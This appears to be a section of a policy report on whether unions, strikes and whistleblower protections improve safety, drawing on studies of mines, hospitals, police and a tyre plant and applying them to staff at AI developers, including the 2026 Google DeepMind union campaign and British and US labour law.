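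The fear of closure could stop workers from unionising. In a 2011 draft, Morantz raises the possibility that the most dangerous mines are also the least profitable, so miners there vote against a union in case the extra costs shut the mine. She knew of no study that had confirmed this. It is also unclear how often unions put employers out of business. Sojourner and Yang cite two studies that found no effect on whether a workplace survived and one that found unions made survival less likely.

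None of these studies tested whether unions do less for safety when non-union rivals undercut unionized employers. A direct test would compare union mines that compete with cheap non-union coal to those that do not.

The closest evidence comes from the decline of the miners' union, during which union mines' safety advantage did not obviously shrink. The share of mines with a union fell from 18.4 per cent in 1993 to 8.9 per cent in 2010, yet the gap in traumatic injuries between union and non-union mines widened. Trained committees may have remained effective under pressure, or the worst-run union mines may have closed, leaving a small group of good ones. The data include only 65 union mines for 2005 to 2010, compared with 294 for 1993 to 1998.

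Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, which offers some further encouragement. A union may be able to stop managers from cutting training to please investors, but it is much less able to resist when the company would otherwise lose the customers who pay its members' wages.

Unions have sometimes defended a hazardous industry for that reason. In 1975, asbestos miners at Thetford Mines, Quebec, went on strike for months, partly over the dust that was damaging their lungs. In 1984, as demand for asbestos fell, unions joined mining companies and the Canadian and Quebec governments in founding the Asbestos Institute, which argued that people could use the mineral safely. This shows that a union may fight hard to make its members' work less dangerous and still oppose ending that work, though one case cannot show how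 common this is.

Staff at AI developers have less to fear from a slowdown than those miners did, because most of them could find another well-paid job. But many own company shares that could lose value as soon as a rival took the lead. A union at a single developer might therefore win better testing that delays a release by a few days, but lack its own members' support for a six-month delay.

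## Whether worker power protects people outside the workplace

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the workplace. Injury rates among workers don't measure whether worker power protects outsiders, so studies of hospital patients, drivers and people who deal with the police are a closer test. Patients seem to have gained a little from nurses' unions, but strikes and bitter disputes have probably caused deaths, and bargaining rights may have made some police more violent.

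### Patients in unionised hospitals

Ash and Seago (2004), in *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality*, compared Californian hospitals with and without a union for registered nurses. After controlling for differences in patients and hospitals, they found that the death rate from heart attacks was 5.5 per cent lower in the unionized hospitals. An earlier version, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, reports a difference of 0.8 percentage points, compared with an average death rate of 14.6 per cent, or about one death fewer for every 125 heart-attack patients.

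Selection could explain this result, because the study compared different hospitals rather than the same hospitals before and after their nurses unionised. Ash and Seago corrected for hidden differences between hospitals and got much the same result, but these corrections can be as fragile as the one in the British research on safety committees.

*Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2014) followed Californian hospitals from 1996 to 2005. Nurses won a union election at 39 of them and lost at 11. To avoid picking favourable results, Dube and colleagues chose in advance 13 outcomes that medical researchers had linked to nursing, such as pressure sores, pneumonia and death in hospital.

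Hospitals where nurses organised had been getting worse compared with other hospitals, so a simple comparison hid any benefit. Once the study allowed for each hospital's own trend, 12 of the 13 outcomes improved after a union win, whether compared with hospitals where the union lost or with all hospitals in the state. The average improvement was small, at about 6 per cent of a standard deviation. Delirium, depression and similar disorders fell by more than half, and metabolic crises such as diabetic shock fell by about 17 per cent. The study estimated that deaths fell by 0.5 per 1,000 patients, from about 23, but the margin of error was more than twice that size.

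Dube and colleagues calculate that 12 of 13 outcomes would improve by chance less than 0.2 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent, and a well-run ward probably prevents several of these problems at once. The group of 11 hospitals where the union lost is also very small.

The largest improvement came in the year of the election, which suggests that the union, or something closely connected with the vote, was responsible. But most new unions could not negotiate better pay or staffing that quickly. Morale might have improved, or managers might have started listening, but Dube and colleagues could not test these explanations. They doubt that union agreements on staffing were the main cause, since California was already preparing to require minimum numbers of nurses by law.

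The results for nursing homes are less encouraging. *Impacts of Unionization on Employment, Product Quality and Productivity* (Sojourner, Frandsen and colleagues) compared homes where a union narrowly won an election with homes where it narrowly lost, which is a stronger method. According to Dube and colleagues, the study found no effect on the quality of care, although the unionised homes employed fewer people afterwards. Nursing homes treat different patients from general hospitals, so both results could be right.

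### When a dispute disrupts the work

The US Congress excluded non-profit hospitals from federal labour law in 1947, partly because it feared that strikes would interrupt care. It brought them back in 1974 but required health care unions to give ten days' notice of a strike.

*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that nurses' strikes in New York State harmed patients. The study covered about two decades and compared patients admitted during a strike with patients at the same hospital at other times and at other hospitals in the region. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3 per cent more likely to die in hospital and 5.7 per cent more likely to need readmission within 30 days. A draft of the study estimated that the strikes caused 138 deaths among about 38,000 patients.

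The higher death rate during strikes was probably not due to hospitals admitting only the sickest patients. Admissions fell by more than a quarter, but the patients who came in were about as old and as ill as usual. If healthier patients had gone to neighbouring hospitals instead, outcomes there should have improved, and they did not. The data do not cover patients after they leave hospital, so they cannot rule out that some of those who died would have died soon anyway.

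Deaths rose by a similar amount even in the 13 of the 50 strikes in which the hospital reportedly hired replacement nurses and admitted about as many patients as usual. Nurses who know the ward, the doctors and the equipment are hard to replace at short notice. Gruber and Kleiner recount in an earlier draft that, after a 17-day strike in 1999, a spokeswoman for one hospital said replacements were not the same as colleagues with five or ten years' experience there.

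Strikes are rare, however, and a union is present all year. The average strike in the study lasted 32 days. A hospital that had one such strike every 20 years would be on strike about 0.4 per cent of the time, so an 18.3 per cent rise in deaths during the strike would raise its total deaths by only about 0.08 per cent. If the union reduced deaths by even 0.1 per cent the rest of the time, fewer patients would die overall. Dube and colleagues' estimate for deaths is far too imprecise to detect an effect that small.

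A dispute can also endanger outsiders while everyone is still at work. Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, studied Firestone's tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois. Since the 1940s Firestone's labour contracts had followed the same pattern as its competitors', which kept any of them from gaining an advantage by cutting wages. In January 1994 the company demanded different terms, including 30 per cent lower pay for new workers and 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night.

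The union went on strike that July, and Firestone hired replacements. In May 1995, with its strike fund empty, the union offered to return without a contract. The company took strikers back gradually, so many of them worked beside their replacements. The two sides did not settle until December 1996. In 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could come off at speed. The US road safety regulator linked the tyres it was investigating to 271 deaths.

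Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute failed more often than those made there before or afterwards, or at other plants. According to a summary of the study's 2003 version, they were about 15 times more likely to have led to a financial claim, while Gruber and Kleiner, citing the published version, give a tenfold difference in defects. The dispute-era tyres also did worse in Firestone's own laboratory tests, which held speed, load and pressure constant, although Firestone had blamed the Ford Explorer's design and Ford's advice to keep tyre pressures low.

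The timing of the defects suggests that inexperienced replacements were not the main cause. According to Krueger and Mas, defects were especially common in early 1994, when the company demanded concessions, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked together. At the time of the first peak, the company had not yet hired replacements or introduced the new shifts. Resentment and poor cooperation are more likely explanations, though production data cannot show what workers were thinking.

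This result comes from one plant, which researchers could study only because its tyres had failed so badly. Krueger and Mas themselves advise caution in applying it elsewhere. A 2008 study by Mas, cited by Gruber and Kleiner, offers some support from another industry. It found that construction equipment from factories with contract disputes sold for about 5 per cent less on the second-hand market.

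### Protection from discipline

Police unions raise a different problem, because the danger to the public can come from the union's own members. Many police contracts give officers rights that make it harder to investigate and punish misconduct. Unions also tend to raise pay, which could make officers behave better because they have more to lose.

In January 2003, Florida's supreme court ruled that sheriffs' deputies, who work for counties, had the right to bargain collectively. City police officers in Florida had been able to do so since 1968. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) used this difference to compare 58 sheriffs' offices with 258 police departments between 1996 and 2015. It counted violent incidents, including assaults, excessive force and sexual offences, in a state database of serious misconduct. Employers had already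 upheld most of the complaints.

After the ruling, violent incidents at sheriffs' offices rose by about 40 per cent relative to police departments. Such incidents were rare, so the increase amounted to about one more incident every five years at a typical office with 210 officers. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2003. The ruling also applied to all the remaining sheriffs' offices at once, which reduces the selection problem.

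The rise in recorded incidents could reflect better record-keeping, since managers who deal with a union may handle complaints more formally. Dharmapala and colleagues reply that incidents also rose at offices that never signed a union contract, where managers had less reason to change how they kept records, though that increase was smaller and only borderline significant. The theory that contracts protected violent deputies does not easily explain this increase, because these deputies had no contract. Dharmapala and colleagues suggest that managers may have become more lenient once their staff could unionise.

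A study by Goncalves, using similar Florida data, compared agencies where officers had voted for a union with agencies where they had voted against one. It found no significant effect and could rule out an increase of more than about 10 to 20 per cent. Most of those agencies were police departments, which already had bargaining rights, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Bargaining rights probably increased violence at the sheriffs' offices, but nobody has shown that weaker discipline was the reason.

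### When staff and outsiders want the same thing

Protecting outsiders also serves workers' own interests when the same condition endangers both. A nurse with too many patients goes home exhausted, and her patients wait longer for help, so a union that wins her a lighter workload also helps them. This probably explains some of the benefit patients get from nurses' unions, but the evidence is indirect. Nursing home staff are often overworked too, but unions there did not measurably improve care, so a shared interest achieves little unless the union wins a change that matters to both groups.

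A labour dispute can also harm outsiders who share the workers' interests. The Decatur union opposed rotating 12-hour shifts, and drivers also had reason to want the people making their tyres to be rested. Some of the New York nurses went on strike over staffing, and their patients might well have supported their demands. In both cases the workers' demands could have helped the public in the long run, but the disputes put people in danger immediately.

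Professional norms might also lead workers to protect outsiders, but none of these studies measured those norms. Nurses train to put patients first and can lose their licences if they do not. Yet Florida's deputies also need a certificate, which the state can withdraw for misconduct. A certificate may not be enough to make officers protect outsiders where they are strongly loyal to one another.

Job protection can help or harm the public, depending on whether the danger comes from managers or from the protected employee. A rule that the employer must prove its case before firing anyone may protect a nurse who reports an unsafe ward, which makes patients safer if managers are ignoring the hazard. The same rule may also make it harder for managers to remove a deputy who beat a suspect, which leaves other suspects less safe.

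### Where staff at AI developers fall

AI staff share the risk of a catastrophe with everyone else, but each of them would bear only a tiny part of the total harm. Suppose a three-month delay would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. An engineer who would pay $1,000 to avoid that risk to himself has a selfish reason to support the delay only if it costs him less than $1,000. The delay could easily reduce his bonus by more than that, and many staff also own shares that gain value from faster development. If everyone in the world would pay $10 to avoid the same risk, the delay would be worth about $80 billion. AI staff therefore have much weaker selfish reasons to protect the public from catastrophe than nurses have to protect the public in their work, and most of the motive has to come from conscience.

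The interests of staff at AI developers are closer to the public's on everyday matters such as workload and deadlines. A team that has four days to do two weeks of safety testing will work late and miss things, much like nurses on an understaffed ward. Staff would benefit from more people, more computing time for tests, and deadlines that move when a test finds a problem. A union could campaign for these without asking its members to give up much.

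Conscience strongly motivates some AI staff, as public resignations and petitions show. But AI researchers need no licence, and no professional body can stop them from practising if they hide a dangerous result. Their field also rewards people for releasing impressive models. A union representing all staff would include both people who worry about catastrophe and people who think that worry is mistaken.

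Staff can also be a danger themselves. An engineer might leave a test system connected to the internet, switch off a monitor that slows down an experiment, or copy a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Strong job protection would cover these employees as well as those who raise concerns. When OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was silencing critics or protecting its systems. An independent arbitrator with access to the evidence might have been able to tell.

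A contract could reduce the risk of shielding dangerous conduct by protecting specific acts. It should protect staff from punishment when they promptly report their own honest mistakes, because the company may otherwise learn of an accident too late, but not when they conceal a mistake or deliberately bypass a security control. The contract should also let investigators question people before their memories and accounts converge. Florida law lets an accused officer see the witness statements and recordings before his interview. Staff at an AI developer should not ask for the same right after a serious incident, although the Florida study did not test that rule, which applied to deputies and police alike.

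### A strike that stops safety work

A strike at an AI developer could halt work on a half-trained model for a month without hurting anyone, whereas hospital patients get worse if nobody treats them. But a strike could harm the public if it also stopped work on models already in use, because somebody has to watch for misuse, fix security flaws and respond when a model does something unexpected.

The employees most willing to strike over safety may be the ones who do safety work, so a strike could slow that work more than it slows the development of new models. Suppose a developer has 900 staff making models more capable and 100 making them safer. If 80 per cent of the safety staff and 20 per cent of the others walk out, 20 people are left working on safety and 720 on capability. That is one safety employee for every 36 people working on capability, compared with one for every nine before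 the strike. Managers under pressure from a rival might then release a model without the safety tests the strikers would have run, rather than wait for them to return.

Organisers could keep safety and security staff at their posts by asking only the teams that train and launch models to stop work. The staff who stayed could still support the strikers, for example by contributing to a strike fund. Such a strike would put more pressure on the company because it would halt the work that earns money, but it would depend on the employees who may be least worried about safety. Employees who stayed at work and refused only certain tasks would take a greater personal risk, since American labour law generally does not protect partial strikes.

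Even this division would be imperfect, because many engineers do both kinds of work. The team that runs the computing clusters supports safety tests as well as training runs, and the engineer who built a model may be the only person who can explain its odd behaviour. Before a strike, the union and the company could agree on who will stay on call for emergencies. Ten days' notice, as in American hospitals, would give staff time to hand over urgent work and pause risky experiments. The company could also promise not to release a new model during the strike, though it would have little reason to agree if a competitor was about to release one.

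Evidence from the Decatur plant suggests that the period around a strike needs as much care as the strike. Drivers noticed bad tyres only after years on the road, and a careless safety test at an AI developer could be just as hard to spot. If a dispute leaves researchers angry or unwilling to talk to colleagues who kept working, the company should have a second team repeat the most important tests from those months before it relies on the results.

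## Union recognition and bargaining at AI developers

Only a union can negotiate many of the contract terms that could help safety staff, and no leading AI developer recognises one yet. Staff at Google DeepMind in London may be the first to win recognition. If they do, British law will require Google to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays, but not over what it builds or who may use its technology. American law requires bargaining over more subjects, but it excludes many senior staff and leaves most product decisions to management.

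### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The union campaign at Google DeepMind began over military uses of AI rather than the risk of a catastrophe. In February 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, dates the campaign to that decision.

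In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, according to Carroll (2026) in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*. Headlines in May announced it as a vote by DeepMind's British staff. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* puts support among the CWU members at 98 per cent. People who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so this result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff want. Fortune (2026) reported that employees in general had not voted, and quoted Google's statement that there had been "no vote to unionize".

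On 5 May the workers asked management to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. Google had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, on terms that allow "any lawful use". According to the Guardian's account, quoted by Lovely, the workers wanted Google to rule out technology designed mainly to hurt people, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU went further, saying in a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) that the workers wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI altogether.

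None of the three demands would directly slow the development of more capable models, although an ethics body might if it had authority over releases. The campaign therefore tests whether AI staff can win a say in their employer's decisions more than whether they would use it to resist racing.

Google refused voluntary recognition on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to its personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

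On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the government body that settles disputes over union recognition. Their supporters expected a ballot in the following months. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that no ballot had taken place by 1 December.

Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May, Fortune put the number at about 1,000 staff, and Bot Mutiny describes the November application as covering roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn gives 1,200, which she also gives as the size of the whole London office. The smaller number may leave out staff in other roles, but the total won't be settled until the two sides agree on which staff to include or the CAC decides for them.

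### How British recognition works

A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can use a compulsory procedure, which applies to employers with at least 21 workers:

1. The union writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit.
2. The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. Talks can last another 20 working days, or longer if both sides agree.
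3. If these fail, the union can apply to the CAC, which checks among other things that at least 10 per cent of the unit are union members.
4. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the CAC decides.
5. The CAC arranges a secret ballot. It can skip the ballot if most of the unit already belongs to the union and it sees no other reason to hold one.
6. If the union wins, the two sides try to agree on how they will negotiate. If they cannot, the CAC can impose a method that the courts will enforce.

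The DeepMind application has reached the third step, and the fourth can take time. The CWU's technology branch has also sought recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, but the two sides could not agree on how to treat managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the CAC set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide the bargaining unit by 20 November. Employers have good reason to contest the unit because adding or removing a department can change the ballot result.

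The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win. Unions used to have to persuade the CAC at the third step that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. They then needed a majority of the votes cast in the ballot and the support of at least 40 per cent of the unit. The act removed the need to show likely majority support at the third step and the 40 per cent threshold, so a union can now win the ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast. If 600 people in a unit of 1,000 vote and 350 of them support the union, it wins. Under the old rule it would have lost, because it needed 400 votes. DeepMind's organisers still hope that more than half the staff will vote, since management could more easily dismiss a union that won on a low turnout.

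Since 30 October 2026, unions have also had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit members. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that employers who keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000. Three days after the right took effect, Google announced that another union, Prospect, could meet staff at its British offices. Prospect wants to recruit enough members to seek recognition itself, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. If Google recognised Prospect for staff whom the CWU and Unite also wanted to represent, those two unions could be unable to seek recognition through the CAC, which generally cannot accept an application for workers who already have a recognised union.

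If the union lost the ballot, the CAC normally could not accept another application from it for much the same group of workers for three years. DeepMind could release several generations of models in that time.

### Pay, hours and holidays

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that management now says they can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Google's refusal in May was also limited to bargaining "on pay, hours and holiday", which none of the workers' three demands concern.

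Google is broadly right about what the law can force it to discuss. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the union gains the right to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. But the law also allows Google to agree to bargain over other subjects, such as an ethics body, and other employers routinely go beyond the legal minimum. If management tells staff that the law limits what they may negotiate, it is presenting its own choice as a legal restriction.

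Even on the three compulsory subjects, the employer has to negotiate but does not have to agree. The standard bargaining method that the CAC imposes requires meetings and a written reply to the union's claim. If the employer still refuses the claim, the union needs some other source of pressure.

Still, a union can use the three subjects to promote safety. Suppose a team receives a 20 per cent bonus if it launches a model by the end of June. Everyone on the team then has a reason to keep quiet about a worrying test result in the last week. A union could propose paying the same bonus when the team finishes its tests, whatever the results, even if the launch is delayed or cancelled. Google would have to negotiate over this because it concerns pay. The union could also propose a limit on night and weekend work before a launch. This concerns hours, and would make it harder to squeeze two weeks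 of testing into four days.

A strike is the most obvious way to add pressure, but British law protects strikes only in a trade dispute, meaning one about matters such as terms of employment or how an employer allocates work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In a later case, a judge in the House of Lords doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily.

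An individual right to refuse resembles the term Denning described, so DeepMind's unions might have a better chance of defending a strike for that right than a strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract.

According to the Guardian, some DeepMind workers have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work they expected to substantially improve Gemini, Google's main AI model, and hide this by continuing to make minor updates. This tactic is the most directly aimed at slowing a developer down, but it has little legal protection. A lawful strike in Britain requires a ballot and advance notice to the employer, so it cannot be secret. A secret slowdown also puts little pressure on managers, because they will not make concessions to end something they haven't noticed. Organisers could announce the campaign without naming participants, but managers would then have reason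 to distrust every disappointing result, including honest ones about safety.

### Who loses protection in the United States

American workers usually win union recognition through an election run by the National Labor Relations Board. They can ask for one once 30 per cent of the proposed unit has signed in support, and the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. Supervisors and managers are excluded, and an employer can generally fire them for supporting a union.

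The National Labor Relations Act lists 12 powers that can make someone a supervisor, including hiring, disciplining, assigning and "responsibly" directing other employees. Having any one of them is enough if the person uses independent judgement on the employer's behalf. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the Board decided that some hospital nurses were supervisors because they assigned colleagues to patients. It indicated that spending 10 to 15 per cent of working time on such duties could be enough. A researcher who assigns experiments to five colleagues might well be a supervisor, while one who only reviews colleagues' code probably is not. Directing a team of AI agents should not count, because the act refers to authority over other employees.

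The rule on managers comes from the courts. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that professors at a private university were managers, because in practice they decided what it taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The court distinguished them from professionals who use expert judgement only within projects their employer assigns. Most engineers at an AI developer would fall into the second group, but a senior scientist who sets the company's research programme might count as a manager.

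Giving a staff committee authority over releases makes it less likely to break the ban on employer-dominated labour organisations, but under *Yeshiva* that authority also makes the committee's members look more like managers. They might gain the power to stop a release but lose their protection from dismissal for using it. A contract could restore some of that protection by requiring a good reason for any dismissal.

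### Decisions an American employer can keep to itself

American employers must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The last phrase covers discipline, workload and workplace safety, among other things, and is much broader than Britain's compulsory list. However, the courts have excluded many business decisions from it.

The leading case, *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), concerned a company that cleaned nursing homes. After a dispute with a home in Brooklyn over a weekly fee, the company ended the contract and dismissed its 35 employees there, who had just voted for a union. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself.

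The court sorted decisions by how closely they concern employment. Employers must bargain over matters such as layoffs and work rules, but not over choices that affect jobs only indirectly, which the court said include "product type and design". Some decisions, such as closing part of a business, are mainly about profit but affect jobs directly. Employers must bargain over these only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

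A developer would surely describe the release of a model as a product decision. If staff argued that a rushed release changes their workload, the company would probably have to discuss the workload but not the release. The company can agree to bargain over releases, but a union that insists on such bargaining after the company refuses, or strikes over it, risks breaking the law.

The table shows which proposals an employer would probably have to negotiate over.

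| Proposal | Britain, under compulsory recognition | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses that do not depend on launch dates | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on overtime before a launch | Yes | Yes |
| Discipline for refusing a task | No | Yes |
| Replacing researchers with AI | No, though large redundancies require consultation | Depends partly on the employer's reason |
| Which customers may use a model | No | Probably not |
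| When to release a model | No | Probably not |

Automating research matters more for racing than most items on the list, because many AI employees fear it will speed up development beyond anyone's control. An American employer generally has to bargain before automating jobs to save on wages, but not before changing the direction of its business. AI developers mainly want to automate research to work faster, so they could argue that they have no duty to bargain. A union would have a stronger case if the company also dismissed researchers to pay for computing power.

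### Complaints on the public's behalf

American law protects employees who act together without a union, but only when they act for their "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The company objected that this had nothing to do with its plant. The Supreme Court sided with the workers because employees can improve their position through politics as well as by dealing with their employer. It added that some causes would be too remote from their interests as employees to be protected.

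The Board applied a strict version of that limit in *Orchard Park* (2004). Employees of a nursing home had called a state hotline to report that the building was too hot. They worked in the same heat, but the Board found that they had called because they were concerned for the patients, and held that the Act did not protect them. On that reasoning, two engineers who warn a regulator that a model could help build a biological weapon would have an even weaker claim to protection, since they cannot point to a working condition like the heat.

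Employees who criticise their company's product can also be lawfully fired in some cases. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in dispute with their employer over a new contract. Some of them handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes as dull but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty.

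Workers who publicly criticize their employer's product can lose legal protection even when they mention a labor dispute. In 2011, workers at a chain of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota put up posters warning customers that staff without paid sick leave might be making their food while ill. The National Labor Relations Board found the posters protected because they concerned sick leave, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that they were disloyal and therefore unprotected.

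These cases suggest how AI staff could word a joint complaint. The act probably does not cover a letter that warns only that a model is dangerous to the public. Staff could also raise working conditions by writing that the company cut testing from two weeks to four days, that people are working through the night and that they are missing faults as a result. The letter would have to be accurate and should not mock the product. Staff who have a reasonable workload and object only to the release would need to rely on whistleblower laws instead.

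### Organising without recognition

Because formal bargaining leaves out so much, some people think AI staff should organise without seeking recognition. The writer Scott Alexander argued for this in a November 2026 post, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff takes this approach. An older example is the Alphabet Workers Union, which has recruited American employees and contractors at Google since 2021 without winning the right to bargain for the whole workforce.

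An unrecognised group can start with 50 people and raise any subject it likes, including release dates, without winning an election or settling who belongs to a bargaining unit. Employees of rival companies can join. Supervisors and managers can too, although the law will not protect them. The group's influence depends on how much the company needs its members, and an AI developer can need them a great deal. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers worry so much about losing researchers that the office has not had layoffs in years.

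The company can also ignore a group without union recognition. It has no duty to meet the group's representatives, give them information or keep promises to them, and there is no contract for an arbitrator to enforce. OpenAI or Google might listen only while researchers are scarce. Recognition is slow to win and narrow in scope, but it lasts through a change of chief executive or a weak job market. Staff can combine the two approaches. For example, DeepMind's staff could win recognition for pay and hours while a wider group presses Google on military contracts.

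American technology workers have little experience of either approach. About 10 per cent of all workers belong to a union, but 3.7 per cent of those in computing and mathematical jobs do. According to Tech Policy Press, the country's largest unions of technology workers are the New York Times Tech Guild, with just over 700 members, and a group of about 2,100 at the University of California.

### Whether AI staff would use a union for safety

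High pay is the usual explanation for the weakness of unions in technology. Well-paid staff have less to complain about, and when much of their pay is in unvested shares, they risk losing those shares if they leave or are dismissed. Google seems to have understood this in 2017, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away because they worried about what Google would do with their work. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Employees on American work visas have even more to lose, since they generally have up to 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor or leave the country.

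High pay did not prevent the DeepMind campaign, whose main demands did not require Google to raise wages. High pay probably limits what staff will sacrifice more than it deters them from joining.

Employees' mixed views are a bigger obstacle. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* warns that workers may care less about safety than management does. Suppose 20 per cent of a developer's staff would give up some pay for slower releases, 30 per cent want faster ones, and the other half care mostly about pay and job security. A union could easily win an election there because that half would benefit from it, but its negotiators would spend most of their effort on pay and job security. An unrecognised group of the first 20 per cent could stay focused on slower releases, though managers could fairly point out that four out of five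 employees had not joined.

A contributor to a similar discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, did not know of any union that had prioritized faster development. This is only mildly reassuring, because almost no AI staff have had a union that could do so, and unions in Quebec did defend the asbestos industry. Another contributor warned that employers may stop hiring people who care about safety if they come to see them as wanting to slow the company down. A union contract can protect current staff, but it does much less for applicants.

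DeepMind's organisers want their campaign to serve as a model for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may not work as well there. One DeepMind employee who spoke to Steinhorn thought that Americans in the industry worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that staff at Anthropic trusted their chief executive more than staff elsewhere trusted theirs. The employee added that some people at Anthropic were still interested in organising, partly because they feared that the company's governance would concentrate power.

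AI staff may not have long to organise. DeepMind employees said they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. Lovely makes the same argument, but is pessimistic about what staff could achieve even now. He thinks they can influence whether their employers sign a military contract, but does not expect them to stop the companies from pursuing their main goal of automating human work.

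## Reporting dangers inside and outside the company

An employee who learns of a danger does not need a union or anyone else's agreement to report it. She would usually start with her manager. If nothing happened, she could try an internal hotline or the board, then a regulator, and finally the press. American law protects her best when she goes to the government and hardly at all when she goes to the press.

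### Telling a manager

Staff often keep quiet even when no rule forbids them to speak. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled a time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and others expected that nothing would change. A sample of 40 is too small to show how common silence is, but both worries are easy to imagine at an AI developer. A researcher who questions a test result in the week before a launch may be wrong, and she will annoy colleagues who have been working towards the date.

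Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI until 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. This is one former employee's impression, and OpenAI did not comment on it.

How a manager treats an employee who speaks up affects whether others will. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, Amy Edmondson found that well-led nursing teams recorded more medication errors than badly led ones, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to admit mistakes.

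The law matters most when the manager reacts by firing somebody. American employers can normally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. In 1959 a California court made an exception for a union official who said he was fired for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. Courts in most other states later adopted similar exceptions for dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for claiming injury compensation.

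Because states adopted these exceptions at different times, economists can compare states that already had one with states that did not. Johnson, Schwab and Koval did this in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* and found that injuries fell after a state limited retaliatory firing. Selection is less of a problem here because a court ruling about one dismissed worker is unlikely to be a response to the state's injury rate. Reporting bias would tend to hide the improvement, since protected workers may report more injuries. But the study covers dangers to workers, not to the public.

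### Internal channels and the board

An employee whose manager dismisses a concern needs another way to report it. American nuclear plants commonly have an employee concerns programme, a small office outside the normal chain of command that takes complaints in confidence, investigates them and reports back. Federal law forbids retaliation against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. Workers can also go straight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so a company that handles complaints badly can expect the regulator to hear about them.

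In the early 1990s an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained that the plant was moving hot fuel into its storage pool in ways its licence did not allow, and managers were slow to act. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in 1996. That year the NRC ordered the owner to bring in independent overseers for its handling of staff concerns, and improvement became one of the conditions for restarting its reactors. The first did not restart until 1998. The shutdown gave managers a strong financial reason to start listening. Few regulators have tied production so directly to whether staff can raise concerns, though one plant is not enough evidence to judge how well these programmes work in general.

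OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, identifies several weaknesses in the policy. The promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. The company could also use legal privilege to keep an investigation out of a later court case, and it is unclear how far the people who run the process are independent of executives. Their independence matters because a hotline achieves little if complaints go to the executive who wants the launch. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked to whom OpenAI's reporting channels report.

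Anonymity also protects employees less than it seems to. If only six people have seen a test result, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it will suspect one of those six.

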